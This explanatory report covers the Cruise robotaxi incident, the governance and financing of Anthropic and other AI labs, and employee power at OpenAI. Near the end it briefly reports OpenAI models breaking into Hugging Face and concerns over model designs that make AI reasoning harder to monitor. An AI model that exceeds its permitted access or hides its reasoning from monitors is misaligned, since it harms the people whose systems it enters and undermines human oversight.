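Cruise knew by 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, because an engineering director named Wood posted this in an internal chat channel with 77 members. By the afternoon, engineers had shown the senior executives a detailed analysis, and the engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called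 the accident an "edge case".

Cruise counted this as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. Even if the software and the streets had stayed the same throughout, a single injury would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The executives were right that the data were thin, but that also meant the data couldn't show the cars were safe. Cruise would have borne the cost of grounding its fleet, whereas people on the street bore most of the physical risk of leaving the cars in service.

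Cruise's silence towards regulators was a separate failure. Before a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody mentioned it on the call. Cruise had planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer any questions, but the internet connection kept failing. It took the same approach with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed its driverless cars. The DMV later said it had not learned of the dragging from Cruise.

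Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It noted that the federal agency received the full video within hours, and that San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Executives were so intent on correcting early news reports, which had not mentioned the Nissan, that they paid little attention to anything else. But Cruise's press staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior members of the press team knew it had not.

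Lawyers who were paid by Cruise and also represented GM reached these conclusions. They did not interview any regulators and could not determine which video Cruise had played for the DMV. Their finding about intent is therefore weaker than their timeline, which rests on dated messages that embarrassed their clients.

The injured woman was harmed most, but GM also lost heavily. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission later suspended a permit as well. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide, recalled its software, changed its senior management and laid off staff. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Justice Department and the SEC also opened investigations.

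Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM blamed poor leadership at Cruise. GM had very little to lose from candor. If Cruise had told regulators about the dragging when it met them on 3 October, it might have kept its standing with them, so the silence looks like an agency failure, in which Cruise's executives served their majority owner badly. But nobody knows what the DMV would have done with full information, and Cruise might have lost its permit anyway because its car had dragged someone.

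Bloomberg's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024) described the crisis as a blow to chief executive Mary Barra's vision of turning GM from a manufacturer into a transportation company. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The accident made both problems worse by keeping the cars off the road, but GM might have abandoned such an expensive project even without it.

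### Why three failures cannot give a rate

A case can show that something happens, but not how often. The Knight case refutes the idea that a firm that bears its own losses will take every cheap precaution. The 2013 Boeing minutes link a concern about costs to a decision about what to tell a regulator, a connection that no survey or share-price study could show in the same way.

Suppose investigators study ten software disasters and find severe schedule pressure in nine of them. Pressure may still not be the cause, because the same ten disasters could come from either of two very different industries of 1,000 projects each.

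| | Projects under pressure | Disasters among them | Other projects | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Industry B | 500 | 9 (1.8%) | 500 | 1 (0.2%) |

In industry A, pressure is everywhere but makes no difference, while in industry B it makes a disaster nine times as likely. The disaster reports would look the same in both, so telling the industries apart requires counting the pressured projects in which nothing went wrong.

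Luu, an engineer who published a summary of the Cruise investigation, thinks the conduct the investigators condemned is normal in technology companies and "probably more transparent" than at most large ones. If so, Cruise's behaviour is evidence about the whole industry but does little to explain why Cruise in particular got into trouble. Luu's view comes from experience in the industry, and the investigation can't confirm or refute it.

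The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS forced the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. The plane landed safely. Boeing's decisions were the same for both flights, but Congress probably would not have investigated the first if the second had not crashed.

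Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge earlier decisions, because it makes the event seem easier to foresee than it was, a tendency psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The 97 e-mails at Knight look like an obvious alarm to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30, but they seemed routine to staff who were used to ignoring such messages. An investigator searching 600,000 pages for mentions of a faulty sensor will find them, but may not notice how many other worries in the same inboxes came to nothing.

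Hindsight cannot explain all the evidence of negligence, because some of it predates the failures. A Boeing test pilot found the slow response "catastrophic" six years before the first crash, and the company kept copying the result into new documents. Knight's $7.5 million loss came ten months before the large one. Such earlier judgements and losses are better evidence of negligence than an expert's later opinion that the danger was obvious.

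The three cases are also famous, which biases the selection toward large companies, sudden accidents and industries with strong regulators. A loss of $460 million in one morning, two crashed airliners and a woman trapped under a driverless car all attracted investigators with the power or access to read private messages. Harm spread thinly over many people rarely attracts them. If thieves steal readable passwords from a small website like the one in the freelancer experiment, its users may never learn which developer stored them that way.

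A regulator could get a better sample by picking 200 software releases at random instead of starting with disasters. It could then have engineers look for skipped tests, unanswered warnings and missing reviews, without telling them which releases later failed.

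## Ownership and control of frontier AI labs

A company's owner doesn't always control it. General Motors, for example, owned most of Cruise but largely left it to run itself. Frontier AI labs separate ownership from control on purpose. Some of their largest investors have no vote, while people with small stakes or none choose the directors. This matters for safety because directors can dismiss the chief executive or order a delay that investors would dislike.

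Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because the company had to publish a prospectus before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. In a prospectus, a company tells investors who owns it, who controls it and what could go wrong.

### Who paid for Anthropic and who votes

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to a passage from its filing quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares in the November offering at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and NVIDIA paid about $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners paid the rest. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips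 or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only two of them give their holders a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the seven co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
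| F | A company belonging to the co-founders, Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on limited matters |

On Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent. Neither can take part in the general vote, which covers most questions that a company puts to its shareholders. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* puts Amazon's holding at 1.92 billion shares, or 34 per cent of Class N. Together, Amazon's two percentages imply that Class N, which has no general vote, makes up about 43 per cent of all Anthropic's shares.

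Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6 per cent stake. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon exchanged them all, it would own 23.8 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon has chosen to keep a cap that prevents this for now.

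The founders' Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If A is the number of Class A votes, the share counts as

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A.

When Class A shares carry 7 billion votes, the single F share carries about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the F share's votes rise to about 8.03 billion. New investors therefore can't dilute the founders' control, however much they invest.

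The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the F share, and a majority decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't use it alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, so public investors could decide a question that divides the founders.

The founders need this arrangement because they own little of the company. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and other rights to shares. Together, the founders hold about 13 per cent of the shares outstanding, or 9 per cent if everyone else's options are also counted. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Amodei's stake of roughly 2 per cent is among the smallest in recent decades for a founder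 who takes a company public as its chief executive.

In its prospectus, Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of share. Unlike most of those companies, Anthropic lets outsiders with no share in its profits choose most of its board.

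The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, and at its end Anthropic takes back the F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace all of these directors at once.

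### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted directors who would balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose when its decisions had consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit.

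The trust has places for five trustees. In late October 2026 it had four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has advised the government on national security.

The trustees don't run the company and, as NDTV Profit notes, cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The published descriptions of their powers don't include stopping a release. To stop a dangerous one, they would first have to appoint directors who shared their concern, and those directors would have to outvote their colleagues. This could take longer than the release itself, unless the directors were already willing to act.

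The trustees may also lack full control over their board majority. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

A right to appoint directors also has no effect on the board until the trustees use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. A month later one of them, Jay Kreps, left the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then counted three directors from the trust among the remaining six. He thought Anthropic was probably counting its own president, Daniela Amodei, as one of the three. Kingston was commenting on an internet forum, not publishing a legal analysis, but his comment shows how hard it was for outsiders to tell which directors the trust had appointed.

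Kingston also worried that nobody on the trust at that time specialised in keeping AI systems under human control. Stubbs, whose background is in physics, joined later. The newsletter thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training could still ask good questions, as a judge does in a medical case, but they would depend on Anthropic's engineers for many of the facts, just as owners of ordinary software firms depend on theirs.

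Even trustees without shares can gain from the company, and one who hopes for a senior job there has a reason not to antagonise the executives. Weinberg and Pau report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. They do not suggest that he acted improperly.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

After reading the October 2026 filing, thezvi claimed that the founders can overrule the trust with employees' help. The claim is plausible because Anthropic never gave the trustees final authority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers described this as a failsafe for shareholders, and the required majority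 was to grow over time. Fortune (June 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

The new share classes may have changed who can assemble such a majority. If the rule required two-thirds of the general vote, for example, the F share would provide three-quarters of the votes needed. Employees' votes could also matter. Before the listing, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported a plan to give employees special shares as a deciding vote on certain questions. The newsletter thezvi adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity, and that Class E expires when Class F does.

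However, Financial Express and NDTV Profit confirm only that Class E shares carry votes on limited matters. They do not say whether those matters include the trust's powers, or what majority is required. Libnanews reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but does not list them. The claim is therefore unconfirmed, and "overrule" could mean anything from blocking one director to abolishing the trust.

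If the claim is true, the trust can protect Anthropic's managers from impatient investors, but it can't protect the public from managers and employees who agree with each other. An employee who has promised shares to charity would gain nothing personally from a higher share price, but might still want the charity to receive more money.

### Control at the other labs

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a public mission, controls OpenAI's commercial company through its power to appoint and remove every director. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest. Later share issues reduce these percentages but do not affect the foundation's right to appoint directors.

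As part of the reorganisation, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees, who can act only through the directors they appoint.

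The independence of OpenAI's foundation is more doubtful. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation's stake also gains value when OpenAI does well, whereas the share that Anthropic's trustees control pays nothing. Although the foundation's profits would go to charity, a director who wants to fund medical research still has a reason to welcome a profitable release. A critic interviewed by Fortune expected OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made a stock-market listing difficult.

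Founders control the companies that own the other large American labs. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with ten votes each. Meta runs its own AI lab.

| Lab | Largest stakes | Who controls votes and appointments |
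|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the seven co-founders about 13% together | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote, which fills three board seats; the trust fills four |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26% (October 2025) | The foundation appoints and removes all directors |
| xAI | SpaceX owns the lab | Musk has supervoting shares in SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns the lab | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have had just over half of Alphabet's votes |
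| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg less than 15% | Zuckerberg has more than 50% of the votes |

Alphabet and Meta can fund AI research from advertising revenue, so their labs depend less on outside investors than Anthropic and OpenAI do. But a researcher who wants to delay a product has to persuade executives who answer to the founders, and no separate body is responsible for representing the public. Public shareholders can't force a delay either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. In that case, some funders wanted more safety than the founder did, so shielding a company from its shareholders can also weaken the influence of those who ask for caution.

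### What directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

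The law leaves directors to decide how much weight to give each of these. They may give up profit to protect outsiders, but they may also decide that a small risk to outsiders is worth a large profit. If they are well informed and have no personal conflict, a court will accept their decision as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. Directors must report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has pursued its public benefit.

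In one version of the earlier hypothetical example, a safety review cost more than it was worth to the firm alone, but less than it was worth to the firm and outsiders combined. Directors of a public benefit corporation could order the review and openly cite the danger to outsiders as their reason. They could also skip it if they had weighed the question honestly.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if that is less, shares worth $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 shares would be enough. A person injured by one of the company's models cannot sue on this ground, though other legal claims may be open to them. The people who can enforce the balance therefore have a financial interest in favouring profit. OpenAI differs because its foundation is a charity, and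 the attorneys general can take the foundation to court if it abandons its purpose.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), thinks that becoming a public benefit corporation adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. Investors in Silicon Valley also rarely sue over such decisions, because they worry about their reputation among founders. This argument is convincing for most precautions, since a firm can usually claim that avoiding a scandal is good for profits, but less so for a precaution that protects outsiders at a permanent cost to the company. An ordinary director would have to disguise that decision as good business, while a director of a public benefit corporation could defend it openly.

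Since 2020, Delaware law has also let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one with the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. Under that default rule, Anthropic's founders could supply the votes themselves, but they would still need the board's approval.

### The argument that these structures protect safety

Weiss uses the term "Aligned Structuring" for any division of control and profits meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Defenders of such structures point out that a firm's funders bear only part of the harm it causes. If funders choose the directors, they can replace a board that spends more than they want on protecting people outside the firm. When a lab takes this power away from its funders, its directors are freer to listen to engineers who ask for more time.

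Anthropic's structure takes most of that power away. Neither Amazon and Google nor the pension funds and private savers who hold Class A shares can vote out a director who delays a model. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the structure makes an unwanted takeover harder. Anthropic also warned buyers that it might make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", so they will find it hard to claim later that a costly delay surprised them. But the warning does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model, nor does it show that Anthropic would.

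The founders' personal finances give them mixed motives. If a delay out of caution cost shareholders $1 billion, Amodei would lose only about $19 million, or about $4 million if he had already given away 80 per cent of his shares, as each founder has pledged to do. But his shares and related rights were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even a fifth of that is about $4 billion, so he would lose a lot if the company failed.

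Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, in which managers knowingly put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, in which they fail to recognise a danger. Independent directors help with conflict problems but may be worse than founders at recognising dangers, because they know less about the product. Knight Capital had a competence problem. Its owners would gladly have paid for a second check of its servers, and a more public-spirited board would not have noticed the old code any sooner.

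OpenAI once went further and limited how much its investors and employees could earn. Weiss objects that such caps can backfire by making investors avoid financial risks. Suppose an investor would get $10 million from an immediate release. A delay to make the product safer would bring either $30 million or nothing with equal probability, for an average of $15 million. Without a cap, the investor might prefer the delay. With a cap of $15 million, the delay is worth only $7.5 million on average, so the investor prefers the immediate release.

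However, the objection depends on which choice is the gamble. If the hasty release offers a chance of $30 million or nothing, while the careful one brings a certain $10 million, the same cap makes the careful choice more attractive. Critics of a race between AI labs fear something closer to this case, where the hasty release is the gamble. Weiss also objects that technology companies often invest to gain early access to a new product or to sell more of their own, and a cap on their shares does not limit those gains. This second objection does not depend on which choice is the gamble.

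### How funders can have influence without votes

Weiss's main criticism is that votes are only one kind of power. A lab needs money, computers and skilled people, and anyone who can withhold them may influence its decisions without a seat on the board. Trustees who care only about the public may still give way if they believe the company will otherwise fail. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back five days later under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff.

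Anthropic's largest obligations are to its suppliers. Bercea gives these commitments for computing capacity from the final prospectus:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2026–2033 | Shareholder, competitor, sells Anthropic's models |
| SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Competitor |
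| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Shareholder, competitor, sells Anthropic's models |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2026–2033 | Shareholder, competitor, sells Anthropic's models |

Anthropic has committed to spend about $900.9 billion. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about $5.9 billion a month. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $6.8 billion a month. The company owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, so it can't cut these bills quickly if it decides to slow down. The bills give Amodei a reason to want a release even if no investor demands one.

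But the fixed payments give the suppliers less reason to interfere. If Anthropic delays a model for three months, Amazon still collects its minimum payment. Amazon would have more reason to worry if the delay threatened Anthropic's ability to pay or the value of its Anthropic shares and notes.

Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through its suppliers. A business can use Anthropic's models through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a commission and passes the rest of the payment to Anthropic. Clubic puts this channel at about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, or roughly $15 billion. A supplier that promoted a rival's model instead could seriously damage Anthropic without breaking a contract or casting a vote. But it would lose commissions, and might lose customers who wanted Anthropic's model.

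Some of Anthropic's financing is also conditional. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones, and Anthropic has already received half of that. This rewards Anthropic for installing more chips, which may make it harder to pause its growth. Amazon's credit facility instead becomes available as Amazon meets its own targets for delivering computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. That condition depends on the lender's performance and does not obviously push Anthropic to release anything.

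Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The stock-market listing has also made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers, at least for a while. Before the offering, it could ask Google for another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Google's purchase turned half of that into cash that Anthropic already holds. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these would cover three and a half years of payments at the current rate without any revenue, though the payments may grow and Anthropic has other costs.

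Anthropic has several suppliers, so no single one can cut off all its computing power. Each of the four in the table accounts for less than 14 per cent of the total commitment. But all four compete with Anthropic in AI, so they may share an interest in seeing it fall behind.

Competition can push a lab's directors to act as its funders would want, even if no funder pressures them. According to the newsletter thezvi's interpretation of the October filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to build better AI. Directors who believe this may reject a delay for the same reasons a profit-seeking investor would. They may also doubt that a delay would protect anybody, since they can slow down Anthropic but not OpenAI or Google, and changing who votes at one lab cannot remove that doubt.

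Weiss adds that unusual structures may harm the public by driving away the money and talent that responsible labs need. Anthropic's offering is evidence against the worry about money, since investors paid more than $100 billion for shares that gave them little or no say. But this is only one example, from a famous company at a time of great enthusiasm for AI, and a smaller lab might not get the same terms.

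### What evidence would decide between the two arguments

Charters and share registers show who could win a vote, but the two arguments differ on what happens before a vote. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that the trust's rules could leave it without practical power even if nobody had intended this. A trust that never removes a director might be powerless, or it might be so powerful that executives avoid any decision the trustees would punish.

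Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers would help test Weiss's view. A clause letting a supplier withdraw money or computers because Anthropic had postponed a model would be direct evidence for it. If the contracts cover only deliveries and unpaid rent, suppliers have less control over safety decisions, though they could still make threats in private.

Records of disagreements would be more useful. An investigator could collect every case in which a lab's safety staff asked for a delay, and note how serious they thought the danger was, what the delay would cost, who opposed it and what the directors decided. Comparing labs would not be enough, because there are few of them and they differ in much more than their charters. Anthropic has a trust and Meta does not, for example, but their founders, products and customers also differ.

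A better comparison would be between similar requests for safety delays at one lab, some made shortly before a large financing round and some shortly after. Directors of a public benefit corporation are supposed to consider costs, so their refusal of the most expensive delays would prove little. But the financing round doesn't change the danger. If directors approved few delays while waiting for the money and most of them after it arrived, funders would be influencing safety decisions without voting on them.

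## Bargaining power and shareholdings of AI lab employees

Employees can influence a lab without a vote by withholding their work, just as a supplier can by withholding computers. In ordinary firms the threat to withhold work is often weak, and many of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues studied lacked the power to act on their concerns. AI researchers may be harder to ignore, because a lab would struggle to replace them. Anthropic's employees also have Class E votes, but only on limited matters.

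### The scarcity argument

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes this bargaining power to supply and demand. Most technology companies can find thousands of people for a given job. An AI expert once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but learning to do it still takes years, and standout researchers earn $5 million or more a year.

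Researchers have more bargaining power when they can leave together. Suppose a safety delay would cost a lab $500 million, and each resignation would cost it $20 million. The lab would rather lose one researcher than accept the delay. But if 30 threaten to resign, refusing would cost $600 million, so the lab should give in. If an ordinary firm could replace an engineer for $100,000, more than 5,000 engineers would have to threaten to resign to force the same delay.

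The 30 researchers have to agree with each other, though, and the lab has to believe their threat to leave. Each may prefer to let the other 29 take the risk. Rival labs are eager to hire, which makes the threat more believable, but a researcher who moves to a rival may end up building the same kind of model there. The Brookings essay concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budget, and that others replace those who resign.

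Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs also fear losing talent gradually, because they will find it harder to keep and hire people if employees conclude that they work for "the bad guys". This gives employees some influence even when nobody threatens to resign. However, a lab depends most on the people who make its models more capable, because it can't train a model without them. Employees who want more testing before a release have less bargaining power, because the lab can release the model without them.

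### How OpenAI's employees defeated its board

AI lab employees showed their power most clearly in November 2023, at OpenAI. The company's nonprofit controlled the commercial business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors.

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for failing to be "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, quit that evening. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that Altman met the board at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday. The directors did not reinstate him, and they replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who had wanted him to return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman a new subsidiary to run.

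On Monday, employees circulated a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. Otherwise, the signers said, they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now regretted it. The other three directors still refused, but Altman was chief executive again within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

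The employees had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly others had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet wired the money. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that it could bring Altman back. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, but no other evidence seems to confirm this.

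The share sale can't fully explain the letter, because 97 per cent of employees signed it, and recent recruits presumably had few shares to sell. Some admired Altman, and others may have found it awkward to refuse when nearly every colleague had signed. Many probably feared for the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's later testimony that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. All these motives favoured signing, so the letter is weak evidence that employees put money before safety.

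The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop OpenAI's employees from leaving. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built similar models for an ordinary corporation. Even a director willing to see OpenAI collapse for its mission would have had little to gain from refusing their demands. The threat to leave was believable because the researchers were scarce, and Microsoft's offer made it easy to carry out.

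It is less clear how far the dispute concerned safety. The board cited Altman's lack of candour and didn't name a dangerous model, but directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Evidence on this came out in 2026, when Elon Musk took OpenAI to trial over its shift towards profit. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that former directors testified about Altman's resistance to their oversight. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, recounts Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

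Murati ran a competing company by the time she testified, and a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023, so even an executive who doubted his honesty could consider his dismissal the greater danger. Most employees had less information than she did. The directors never gave them a detailed explanation, so they were asking employees to risk their jobs and savings for reasons the employees couldn't assess.

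### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their *vested equity*, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that the equity he could lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause on vested equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. OpenAI then removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

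A threat like this can silence people even if the company never acts on it. A former employee with $2 million in vested equity who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking publicly, and usually gains nothing by it. The agreement also weakened the threat to resign, since a lab has less to fear from a resignation if the person leaving can't explain why.

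The "right to warn" letter followed in June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they objected to broad confidentiality agreements that prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They wanted labs to stop punishing criticism about risks and to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted employees to be free to go public if those channels failed. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

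California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, grants part of this. A lab may not retaliate against a safety employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

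The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a danger while doing other work may have to rely on more general laws. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or outside researchers.

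That last limit matters for a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had raised concerns about new model designs that could make an AI's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Korbak had also worked with METR, an outside organisation investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access.

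OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Its investigators had looked at private messages between some of them and an outside safety researcher. All three deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that they had followed the rules in place at the time.

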